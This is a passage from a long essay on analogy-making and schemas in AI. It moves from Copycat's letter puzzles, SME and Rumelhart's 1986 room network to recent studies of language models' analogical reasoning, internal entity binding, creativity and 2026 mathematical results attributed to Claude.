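
The program builds its description of each puzzle in a separate workspace. At first, this contains only the letters and notes on which are neighbours and which are at the ends. The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges between letters or groups that play similar parts in two strings. For instance, a bridge from the c of abc to the k of ijk records that both are rightmost. The program writes a rule for the change from abc to abd by filling in the blanks in "Replace ___ by ___". To get an answer, it translates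 this rule using the slippages the bridges record.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building, and as in *The Society of Mind*, no central controller directs them. One codelet might check whether two neighbours are the same letter, another might estimate how well a proposed group fits, and a third might build the group or destroy a competing one. Codelets wait in a pool, and the program picks one at a time at random, favouring those with higher urgency. When a concept is active, it adds codelets that look for more instances of it.

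The lottery is a deliberate departure from programs like AM, which always did the top task on its agenda. It means that many weak hints can together outweigh one strong hint. Suppose the pool holds one codelet of urgency 10 and a hundred of urgency 1, all exploring the same idea. A strict ranking would run the single codelet first, and if others like it kept arriving, the hundred would never run. In the lottery, there is a ten in eleven chance that the next codelet will be one of the hundred.

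A number from 0 to 100, called the temperature, controls how much chance affects these choices. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds structures that support one another, and rises when they break. Suppose one letter deserves twice as much attention as another. At a middling temperature, codelets choose it about twice as often. Near 100 they hardly favour it, and near 0 they choose it far more than twice as often. The program thus explores widely while its description is poor and becomes more conservative as the description improves. Hofstadter and Mitchell realised only later that the final temperature could also roughly measure how good an answer is.

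### From xyz to wyz

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) contains the fullest record of a run in which Copycat revises its description of xyz.

| Stage | What the workspace contains | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Three strings of unconnected letters | 100 |
| First structures | Some bonds, and a bridge from c to z because both are rightmost | 76 |
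| First complete description | abc and xyz both read from left to right as successor groups, with bridges a–x, b–y and c–z | Almost 0 |
| Failure | The rule requires a successor for z, and there is none | 100 |
| Revision | A bridge from a to z, and part of xyz read from right to left | 60 |
| Second complete description | xyz read from right to left as a predecessor group, with bridges a–z, b–y and c–x | Low |

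The first description is excellent by the program's own measure, and it would have given a good answer for ijk. It fails only when a codelet tries to carry out the rule. The temperature then jumps to 100, so codelets can easily break structures that were almost unbreakable a moment before, and they soon break the bridge from a to x. The program also identifies z as the cause of the failure and strongly activates the concept Z. Activation spreads from there to "last letter of the alphabet" and then to "first letter of the alphabet", neither of which had seemed relevant before.

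After several other attempts, a codelet proposes a bridge from a to z. The bridge needs two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". Both replace a concept with its opposite. The program begins to reread xyz from the right, as z, y, x, where each letter is the predecessor of the one before. The new bonds support the new bridge, the temperature falls, and c ends up matched with x. The program then translates "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" as "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor" and answers wyz.

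Copycat learns from a failure by making whatever caused it more prominent, along with its neighbours in the network. In McCarthy's checkerboard puzzle, a solver who keeps ending up with two bare squares has to choose which of their features to think about. Copycat's method works for xyz because Hofstadter and Mitchell had linked Z to "last" and "last" to "first". A similar program for the checkerboard would need a link from a square to its colour, short enough to make colour prominent, and its author would have to avoid adding that link just because she knew the proof.

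### Obvious answers and good ones

In 1989 the program rarely reached wyz. More often it answered xyd, or left xyz unchanged by replacing every c with d, or gave yyz. It reached yyz through an incomplete revision, changing "rightmost" to "leftmost" but not "successor" to "predecessor". On most runs, the program either never built the bridge from a to z or quickly destroyed it.

Mitchell's 1993 book on Copycat reports the program's answers to another puzzle with a hidden solution: if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become? Most people say mrrkkk. But the groups in mrrjjj have lengths of one, two and three, so the lengths increase in steps, as the letters in abc do. Extending the last group from three letters to four gives mrrjjjj. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) reprints the results of 1,000 runs. Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times, with an average final temperature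 of 43, and mrrjjjj 42 times, with an average of 21. A lower temperature indicates a better answer by the program's own measure, so Copycat rated mrrjjjj higher but found it much less often.

*The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) reports an earlier set of 650 runs, in which the same two answers had average temperatures of 42 and 14. Mitchell and Hofstadter concluded that an answer's obviousness and its elegance are independent. The program also gave odd answers, such as drrjjj, but rarely. They accepted this as a consequence of flexibility, since a program that could never consider a strange idea would also miss the good ones.

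In one run that reached mrrjjjj, a codelet recorded fairly early that the group rr has a length of two. The program didn't build on this, and the concept of length began to fade. Later, with rr and jjj both grouped, the program tried treating the single letter m as a group too, which revived the concept of length. Since abc had already made the program look for successors, codelets soon connected one to two and two to three. The temperature ended at 11. If the program had stopped before making the second connection, it would have answered mrrkkk at a temperature of 36.

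A low temperature means that the parts of a description fit together, by standards that Hofstadter and Mitchell set when they assigned depths and strengths. It isn't independent evidence that an answer is good, though for these puzzles it agrees fairly well with what people say when they see the answers. Anyone can check the program's behaviour, because Mitchell published its code and fargonauts' *Copycat* is a free Python version of about 5,000 lines. By contrast, researchers had to rebuild MINSTREL, and enthusiasts had to recover Eurisko from an archive. In an example of ten runs on ppqqrr in the Python version's documentation, six produced ppqqss, with an average temperature of 23.4, and four produced ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3.

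### A frame-shift in small steps

When Minsky's thinker changes frames, she keeps what she has already put in the shared terminals. Copycat similarly keeps the letters of xyz and the bridge from b to y but changes the roles of the other letters. However, it makes the change piece by piece and never fetches a second complete frame. The description of xyz as a predecessor group running from right to left did not exist until codelets assembled it.

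Copycat also specifies several things that Minsky left open. He gave no rule for how good a fit must be. Copycat has a temperature that falls as the fit improves, and a lower temperature makes the program more likely to stop and less likely to change course. Minsky didn't say how a thinker knows which mismatch matters. In Copycat this depends on the activation of concepts, which in turn depends on what codelets have found so far. Minsky's difference pointers have fixed labels such as "too few backs", while the label on a Copycat link is a concept whose importance rises and falls, so one discovery can bring many pairs of concepts closer.

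Copycat does not learn from earlier runs. It begins every run in the same state, so it can hit the same obstacle with z repeatedly without storing a pointer or a censor. It invents new descriptions but no new concepts. Metacat (1999), a later program from Hofstadter's group, added the ability to monitor its own actions.

The tiny world also removes several difficulties that a person faces. Copycat never has to search its memory for a similar case, because the puzzle supplies abc and abd. It assumes that exactly one letter changes. It has no information about the shapes or sounds of letters, or the words they might spell. With only 60 concepts, even an unlikely one has a reasonable chance of becoming active, whereas a person with a hundred thousand might wait a very long time for the right one.

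Hofstadter and Mitchell defended Copycat's small world by comparing it to the frictionless surfaces of physics. "Successor" stands for any relation between two things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and abc for any group that such a relation holds together, such as a family. But physicists can add friction to their equations and test the result, while nobody had shown what happens to Copycat's method when one adds ordinary knowledge, as Mitchell acknowledged in 2001. She thought the method would still work, and pointed to two related programs, one that finds analogies between objects on a café table and one that designs letters in a consistent style, though both of these also work in small worlds.

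### Who writes the description?

Most analogy programs of the time started with finished descriptions. The best known was the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner developed in the 1980s from Gentner's theory of analogy. It takes two sets of statements and looks for the best match between their relations. In a common example comparing the solar system with an atom, one set might contain the statements that the sun attracts the planet, that the sun is heavier than the planet, and that these facts cause the planet to orbit the sun. The other contains the statements that the nucleus attracts the electron and is heavier than it.

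SME matches "attracts" with "attracts" and "heavier" with "heavier", which pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It ignores the sun's yellow colour, because colour is a property of one object and not a relation. It gives priority to relations that belong to a connected system, particularly a causal one, over isolated matches. It then carries over relations that are missing from the description of the atom, and so infers that the electron goes round the nucleus. Like Minsky's defaults, such inferences are not guaranteed to be true, and this one is false in modern physics.

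David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the programmer has done the hard part before a program like this starts. People know thousands of facts about the sun, including its age, its spots and its use in growing tomatoes. The programmer selected the few that an atom shares and expressed them in matching terms. Chalmers and his colleagues argued that this selection can't be a separate first step, because what matters about a thing depends on what it is compared with. In Copycat, for example, the lengths of the groups in mrrjjj become relevant only when abc leads the program to look for an increasing sequence.

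Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that most of the specific criticisms of SME were wrong, and that "analogy is high-level perception" was too vague to be a technical proposal. They defended using separate modules to retrieve a similar case, match it and draw a general lesson from it. Modules can still take turns, as in Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which explains physical events by analogy. It uses a first match to decide what to analyse next, then matches again. Forbus and colleagues also pointed out that Copycat works only with letters, while SME can match descriptions of anything, including those produced by other programs.

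ACME, another matching program, represents each possible pairing as a unit in a network, and the units support or suppress one another until they settle. Mitchell had complained that ACME considers every possible pairing, and that its descriptions are tailored by hand to each problem and carry no meaning. Burns and Holyoak (1994), who supported ACME, responded in *Competing Models of Analogy* by testing it on letter puzzles like Copycat's, using only knowledge that Copycat has. ACME produced the most common answers, along with some that people give but Copycat can't.

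SME and Copycat both depend on material written by hand. An SME user may write a new description for each comparison, and will then almost inevitably know the answer while writing it. Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote one set of concepts for a very large number of puzzles, so they could not build in each answer separately. Copycat therefore has the better claim to have found wyz by itself. But it doesn't follow that describing and matching must form a single process. Copycat shows that a comparison should be able to change a description, and a modular program that alternates between describing and matching, as PHINEAS does, can meet that requirement.

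### Letter puzzles for language models

A language model learns about letters from text, so it needs no hand-written description of the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. Sceptics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), shuffled the alphabet and widened some steps from one letter to two, and GPT-3 failed even simple versions of the problems.

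Mitchell returned to the subject with Martha Lewis in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which compared people with several GPT models on analogies that used altered alphabets. The models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's changed little. To check whether a model had understood a new alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell also asked it which letter came just after or before a given one.

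Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. GPT-4 did worse than people on a shuffled alphabet, but matched them when it could write and run code to find each letter's position. This is a fair defence, since a person who loses her place in a strange alphabet may still understand the puzzle.

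The models in that dispute are several generations old. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in a single shuffled alphabet. Half used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

| Model | Correct, one place apart | Correct, two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
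| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study by Webb and his colleagues, people got 51.5% of the two-place problems right. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes, so the best models can now solve these problems even with an unfamiliar alphabet. The weaker models had particular trouble repairing a sequence that contains one wrong letter. In the two-place version, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these repair problems right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%. The companies' models ran with different amounts of computation, which may partly explain the ranking.

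In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models could mostly replace a last letter with its successor after seeing two examples, but did much worse at replacing a first letter with its predecessor, as in bcd to acd. One of them, from Google's Gemma family, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the new first letter right only 23.6% of the time. People also know the alphabet better forwards, but Hofstadter and Mitchell designed Copycat to read it equally well both ways.

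These tests measure whether a model can carry a rule into an unfamiliar alphabet. Each problem has one correct answer, and the rule always works. The xyz puzzle instead tests what a solver does when the rule breaks down. Asking a language model about xyz itself would prove little, since the puzzle and its best answer have been in print since the 1980s. A better test would pose the same kind of puzzle in an unfamiliar alphabet. For example, in a five-letter alphabet with the order m, q, a, t, z, if mqa changes to mqt, what does atz change to? The rule fails because z is the last letter, and the mirror-image answer is qtz. A researcher could make thousands of such puzzles and ask people which answers they find best.

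## Schemas in neural networks, from a 1986 model of rooms to today's language models

Copycat's temperature is a single number that measures how well a whole description fits, and Minsky distrusted such numbers. In the 1974 memo, he called a number a "dead end" for further thought, because it evaluates a situation without summarising it. "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it," he wrote. One of his examples was a chess program's score for a move, which can show that the move is bad but not why. Another was the instruction to pick up the big red block. If someone cares about weight, the biggest block is the heaviest, but if she wants to prop a window open, it is the longest. A program that has reduced every block to one figure for size can no longer tell which is heaviest and which is longest.

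Minsky accepted numbers for jobs that end in immediate action, such as combining muscle movements or filtering what the senses detect, but he wanted them "on tap, not on top". The memo itself includes a numerical scheme, in the part Fahlman contributed. Fahlman expected to measure a frame's fit by a score that rises a little for each matching feature and falls a little for each trivial mismatch. He thought a more complex scheme might be necessary but could not yet see why.

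A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another on or off. Such networks had become popular again by 1991, when Minsky extended his argument to them. He thought purely numerical networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning. Without a separate short-term memory, a network can't try one possibility, return to where it started and try another. Networks also have trouble with scenes containing several objects, because they have to sort out which features belong to which object.

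Minsky's most serious complaint was that such networks are opaque. Whatever a network has learned is spread over its weights, where no other process can read it, criticise it or build on it. He expected this to limit a network's further learning. He was equally critical of purely logical systems, which he thought could not handle loose analogies, and he wanted machines that combined both kinds. He dismissed the hope that one huge network could learn to do everything, because the brain itself was the product of a vast evolutionary search. But he conceded that networks might keep improving until they were large enough for every practical purpose.

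### Forty facts about a room

One of the best-known networks of the period was a direct response to frames. Rumelhart and Ortony had proposed in 1977 that the default for one slot should depend on what fills the others, but no program had managed to do this. Frustration with schemas first led Rumelhart to neural networks. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, described a small network that does the job of a room-frame without containing a frame. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for computing with many simple units at once.

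They began with 40 descriptors of rooms, including a ceiling, five sizes from very small to very large, furniture such as a desk or a sofa, and smaller things such as a toaster and an ashtray. They asked two people to imagine an office and say which descriptors applied to it. Then they asked about a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and started again with another office, until they had 16 descriptions of each type, 80 in all.

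Each descriptor became one unit in the network. The weight between units i and j depends on how often the two descriptors go together:

w(i, j) = ln [ p(both) × p(neither) / ( p(only i) × p(only j) ) ]

p(both) is the proportion of rooms that have both descriptors, and ln is the natural logarithm. The counts below, for 80 rooms, are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Both | Neither | Only the first | Only the second | Weight |
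|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven and refrigerator | 15 | 63 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Telephone and clock | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sofa and oven | 1 | 49 | 15 | 15 | −1.5 |

The weight is large and positive if two descriptors are usually present or absent together, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Some combinations never occurred in the 80 descriptions, which would have made a weight infinite, so Rumelhart and colleagues gave every combination at least a tiny probability. Each unit also has a bias, ln [ p(on) / p(off) ], which reflects how common its descriptor is. An oven that appears in 16 of the 80 rooms has a bias of −1.4, so its unit tends to stay off unless something turns it on.

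### Switching on the oven

To use the network, someone fixes one or two units on and lets the rest settle. Rumelhart and colleagues always turned on the ceiling unit, to indicate that the subject was a room, and in one run they also turned on the oven unit. The program then repeatedly picks a unit at random and adds its bias to the input it gets from other units. The unit moves towards on if the total is positive and towards off if it is negative.

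With the invented figures, and leaving the ceiling aside, the refrigerator gets 6.9 from the oven and −1.4 from its own bias, so it comes on. The sofa gets −1.5 from the oven and −1.4 from its bias, so it stays off. Once the refrigerator is on, it helps turn on other things that go with refrigerators. In the actual run, the coffee cup came on weakly, then the sink and the refrigerator, then "small", the toaster and the coffeepot. The network stopped changing with 15 units on, including a stove, a cupboard, a clock, a telephone, and a window with drapes.

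That is a typical kitchen, though the network has no unit for "kitchen". When the network started with a desk, a bathtub, a sofa or a bed instead, it produced a typical office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. Its forty units, each on or off, have about a trillion possible combinations, but starting from the ceiling and one other descriptor, the network ended in only five of them.

The physicist John Hopfield had explained in 1982 why networks like this settle. One can give every state of the network a score, which Rumelhart and colleagues called its goodness of fit:

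G = sum over pairs of w(i, j) × a(i) × a(j) + sum over units of input(i) × a(i)

where a(i) is how strongly unit i is on. If the weights are the same in both directions and the units change one at a time, every change raises G or leaves it alone. The network therefore climbs until no single change can improve the fit. One can picture G as a landscape whose five peaks are the five typical rooms. The peaks for the office and the bedroom have a high ridge between them, while a deep dip separates both from the bathroom.

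An FRL programmer can point to the frame for a kitchen, print it or delete it. Nobody can do this with the 1986 network, because it stores only 780 weights and 40 biases, and all five rooms use all of them. The pattern for a kitchen exists only while the network is in that state. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote, "Schemata are not things." A slot is also only a pattern in the weights. For example, the five size units inhibit one another, so normally only one can stay on. The default size depends on the room: very small for a bathroom, small for a kitchen, medium for a bedroom, large for an office and very large for a living room.

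Defaults also depend on one another, as Rumelhart and Ortony had wanted. When the team switched on both a bed and a sofa, the network produced a large room instead of its usual medium-sized bedroom, and added an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The result was in effect an expensive bedroom. In FRL, the default size would stay at medium unless somebody wrote a procedure to change it for bedrooms with sofas. Small groups of units also act as subframes. The default office has no window, but if someone switches on the drapes, the best fit includes a window too.

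This offers an answer to where schemas come from, a question Bartlett and Minsky left open. As experience changes the weights, some groups of units come to support one another strongly and others weakly. Schemas can therefore form without anyone deciding which sets of facts should become one, and they can exist to varying degrees. But the room network only illustrates this answer, because the team calculated its weights directly from the descriptions instead of letting it learn them. They also chose the 40 descriptors, asked about five sharply different types of room, and altered the data slightly to bring out certain points. They presented the model as a quick example.

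### Two chairs and a studio flat

The network has one unit for an easy chair, so it cannot represent a room with two of them. It also can't record which thing plays which part. A similar network for the fable of the wolf and the lamb might have units for "wolf", "lamb", "upstream" and "downstream". All four would be on, and nothing would show which animal was upstream, although the story depends on it. Minsky's terminals hold this information. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested giving the network several sets of units, one for each chair and the role it plays in the room. That would work, but someone would have to decide in advance how many chairs a room may have.

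Changing frames is in one way easier than in Minsky's scheme. All rooms use the same 40 units, so if new evidence changes the network's interpretation from a living room to a kitchen, the window unit can stay on without anyone having to set up shared terminals. But the network only moves toward states that better fit its connections and input, so once it has settled on a bedroom, it stays there until the input changes. It has nothing like a difference pointer to suggest another room.

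The network can give a studio flat with a bed and an oven a low goodness of fit, G. Minsky complained about uninformative numbers like this, but here the considerations behind the number are easy to recover. G is a sum and every unit has a name, so a person or a program can look through the terms and find the large negative one that joins the bed to the oven. In larger networks that learn their own weights, most units have no obvious meaning, so Minsky's complaint is harder to answer.

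Rumelhart and colleagues also asked how a system could think if, given a fixed input, it settles on one interpretation and stops. They answered that an interpretation can include an action, which changes the world and so produces a new input. A second network can learn to predict the result of each action. If its predictions replace the real input, the system can run through a series of events without acting. They built such a pair of networks for tic-tac-toe, and it could play imagined games.

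Rumelhart and colleagues thought people reason logically in a similar way. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but with the numbers written one above the other, anyone who has been to school can see that the first step is to write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. Writing it down makes the next step just as easy to see. Later, people can imagine the paper instead of using it. In this view, logic is mostly a matter of arranging problems so that pattern recognition can solve them a piece at a time. Rumelhart and colleagues agreed with Minsky that logic is not the basis of thought. Their account also shares the main gap in his, since they had no model of how people invent notations such as the layout for long multiplication. They suspected that this might be the highest human intellectual ability.

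### Scripts and frames in language models

A language model is also a network of weighted connections, but it has billions of weights or more, while the room network had 780. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Nobody gives it descriptors, slots or scripts. People often write about restaurants, birthday parties and hotel rooms, so the model has plenty of material from which to learn what Schank and Abelson wrote by hand.

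A model that can describe a visit to a restaurant may still not understand why the steps come in that order. *CAT-Bench* (Lal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about recipes, such as whether one step has to happen before another. A cake has to be mixed before it is baked, for example, but other steps could happen in either order. The best model scored only 0.59 out of 1 when it answered directly, and the best result with explanations and worked examples was 0.73. The models too often judged that a later step depended on an earlier one, perhaps because it came later in the text. SAM would have had the same weakness, since a script stores the usual order of events without the reasons for it. The models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

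Researchers who test systems on frames in the linguistic sense can check the answers against FrameNet, a database that the linguist Charles Fillmore started at Berkeley in 1997. It describes more than a thousand frames and the words that call them up. "Buy", "sell" and "cost" all belong to the frame for commercial transactions, which has places for a buyer, a seller, goods and money. One standard test is to choose the right frame for a word in a sentence. For example, "ran" needs a frame about moving in "She ran to the shop" and one about being in charge in "She ran the shop".

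*Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* (2025) found that language models could choose the right frame for a word in context fairly well from instructions alone. Training them further on FrameNet made them substantially more accurate, and much of the improvement carried over to other kinds of text. The models could also write sensible definitions of frames. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (Devasier and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder task of finding which words in a sentence fill which of a frame's slots, using models with between half a billion and 78 billion weights. Larger models generally did better, though small ones could come close after training on examples. All of them did worse on texts unlike those in FrameNet.

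These experiments show that a model can sort words into frames when asked, but not that it uses anything like a frame otherwise. A person can also learn to label sentences with a linguist's categories without using those categories to understand them. To find out whether a model uses frames, one has to look at what happens inside it.

### Who lives where

The most convincing results so far concern the problem that the room network could not solve. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models short passages such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok" and asked where Alice lives. A model that only recorded which names and cities were present could not answer. They found that the models add a kind of tag to their internal representation of each item, with one matching pair of tags for Alice and Paris and another for Bob and Bangkok. When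 the researchers changed only the tags, the models switched the two cities, which shows that the tags cause the answer.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine several methods to retrieve such facts from a list. They rely mainly on position, such as Ann being in the third sentence. Position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, and models then also use the content of the fact and something like a direct pointer to the name. The paper's account of how these methods combine matched the models' predictions about 95% of the time, across nine models and ten tasks.

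A temporary link between a role and whatever fills it closely resembles what Minsky called a pronome. He had to propose it as a special device, but here it developed through training on text. It also weakens his 1991 argument about short-term memory. Language models are usually designed to refer back to everything earlier in their text, so they can keep several people and several cities apart.

There is also some evidence that a language model can use a few details to call up a larger picture, as Minsky's hotel guest does. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one test they described a patient in late pregnancy with severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, high blood pressure and abnormal liver results, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should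 ask about. The model chose disturbed vision. The researchers found activity inside the model that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. When they suppressed this activity, the model instead chose loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

The Present Illness Program did much the same in 1976 with frames that doctors had helped to write. The experiment on Claude shows that the diagnosis was an actual step on the way to the question, but not that the model has a pre-eclampsia frame with terminals, markers and defaults. The room network gets from an oven to a toaster without a frame, and similar mutual support among many small pieces might lead from pre-eclampsia to vision. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

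### Original, and rather alike

Minsky thought it was easy to make a machine produce something unusual but hard to control it well enough to be useful. Several experiments have tested both claims on language models, though most used models that are now old.

One quick test of originality is to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. "Cat, dog, horse" scores badly, and "cat, treaty, volcano" scores well. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on this test. Some of the models, including GPT-4, beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better on average than any model. The models also repeated themselves, so a list that looks original alone can look stale among a hundred others. One model put the word "ocean" in nearly all its lists,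 while no word was nearly as common in people's answers.

The same thing happens when people use a model for ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea or for up to five. Readers who did not know which stories had been written with help rated those written with up to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those written without help. The least inventive writers gained most. But the stories written with help were more like one another. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to models from many companies. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, so using a different company's model does not restore much variety.

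Each person has their own stock of frames, but the users of one model all draw on the same stock, and different companies' models learn from much the same text. Minsky's comparison of great ideas with lucky mutations requires variety in the population as well as a culture that keeps the best ideas. A million copies of one model may therefore explore fewer directions than a million people, although they could explore each one much faster.

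The usefulness of ideas takes longer to measure. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected research ideas about language models from more than 100 specialists and from a language model, and had other specialists judge them without knowing their source. The judges thought the model's ideas more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible. In a sequel, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours doing so. After reviewers saw the results, their ratings fell much more for the model's ideas than for the people's, and the model's advantage disappeared. This fits Minsky's view, since an idea's flaws, like those of the gentleman's argument in the pastry shop, may become apparent only when someone tries to act on it.

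### A refutation and a proof

Flaws can be exposed more quickly in mathematics, where the results of 2026 have gone far beyond short stories and lists of nouns. One result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions that each require at least one of three things to be true. One condition might be that Ann comes to the party, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home. The question is whether any combination of choices satisfies all the conditions. With 100 yes-or-no choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

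Methods faster than trying everything have long existed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that any method still takes exponential time in the worst case. Roughly, the time must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n, the number of choices. Many other results relied on this assumption.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like the square root of n, for example, going from 100 choices to 10,000 would raise it from 10 to 100 instead of from 100 to 10,000. The method also counts how many combinations satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words)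 in the process. People then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

The other result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt was useful, as Minsky wanted failed attempts to be, because it improved a different result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. In *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this interesting research that went beyond solving problems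 people feed to a machine.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. He had guided the approach, but said Claude far outpaced him near the end. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several different checking programs had accepted it. Williams also describes a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. Masullo had shown it to colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians were still working through it when Alpöge announced his.

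AM also found conjectures about numbers, but it could not prove any of them, and Lenat had to pick out the good ones. The new results need much less of this help because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, without relying on a reader's judgment. People still decided what was worth proving. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for over a century and a half, and a whole field had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so everyone agreed in advance that an answer would matter. Claude's improved bound comes closer to what AM attempted, since nobody had asked for it, though mathematicians had been trying to raise the quantity for decades.

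The refutation and the proof are both valuable and new to everyone. On the evidence of 2026, a machine can be creative in mathematics at the highest level, and any argument that it cannot has to show why these results don't count.

### Numbers, records and logic

The system that produced them has no hand-built frames and stores what it has learned in weights. This is strong evidence against Minsky's expectation that a single large network could not learn to reason. His 1991 concession has turned out to be the better forecast, since networks have kept improving as they grew to sizes he could hardly have imagined.

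Minsky's argument against numbers holds up better if it is limited to the case he described in 1974, in which a single number, such as a chess score, replaces a whole analysis. One number can't show what went into it. But a language model's internal state consists of many thousands of numbers at every step, and the experiment with Alice and Bob shows that they can hold a structured description in which the parts keep their roles. That description is not easy for people to read, so his complaint about opacity still applies.

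The way these models work on hard problems also supports Minsky's claim in the memo that a process gains from being aware of what it has done only if it can examine a record of it. The 14 million tokens that Claude wrote on the way to its algorithm are such a record. Each new step could depend on everything written before, including failed attempts, whereas a network that settled on an answer in one go would have had no earlier steps to consult. Rumelhart and colleagues described a student with a pencil who works in a similar way, looking at what is on the paper to see what to write next.

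Lean belongs to the tradition that Minsky attacked. It requires complete consistency and rejects a proof if one step in 17 million doesn't follow. Logic has a much more important job here than the limited one Minsky allowed it. When Anthropic formalised an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it pointed out that a single error can invalidate everything after it, and that checking a new result by hand can take years. A process that guesses freely becomes far more useful when its results are strictly checked. The division of labour is still roughly Minsky's, because logic did not supply the ideas. This kind of checking is also a special advantage of mathematics, since no program can do the same for everyday situations such as a birthday party.

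A proof that passes the check can still leave people dissatisfied. When AI settled another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July 2026, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models give the "how" without the "why". He said that one can confirm the result is correct, but it would be nice to have a story to go with it. Anthropic's page on its 3-SAT algorithm rates human understanding of the work as "some parts". A certificate from Lean is a verdict, like a chess score. The 17 million lines contain every reason, but hardly in a form that a person can use.

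### Did the model change frames?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis ought to be a good place to look for a new way of seeing something. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a solution would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In Minsky's terms, making such a connection means joining frames from distant subjects and repairing whatever doesn't fit. Four days after the proof was announced, Williams wrote that it was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained reusable new ideas. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. It is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so people have a much better chance of finding out whether the proof contains such ideas.

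The 3-SAT paper contains a similar hint. Its references range from work on the complexity of logic puzzles to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would connect with such puzzles. Seeing one subject as an instance of the other would be the kind of leap that interested Minsky. But the references reflect the finished argument, not how the model reached it. The model might have redescribed the problem in a single step, or it might have tried hundreds of known techniques until one worked, which would be closer to the fast, shallow exploration that Minsky attributed to the unconscious mind.

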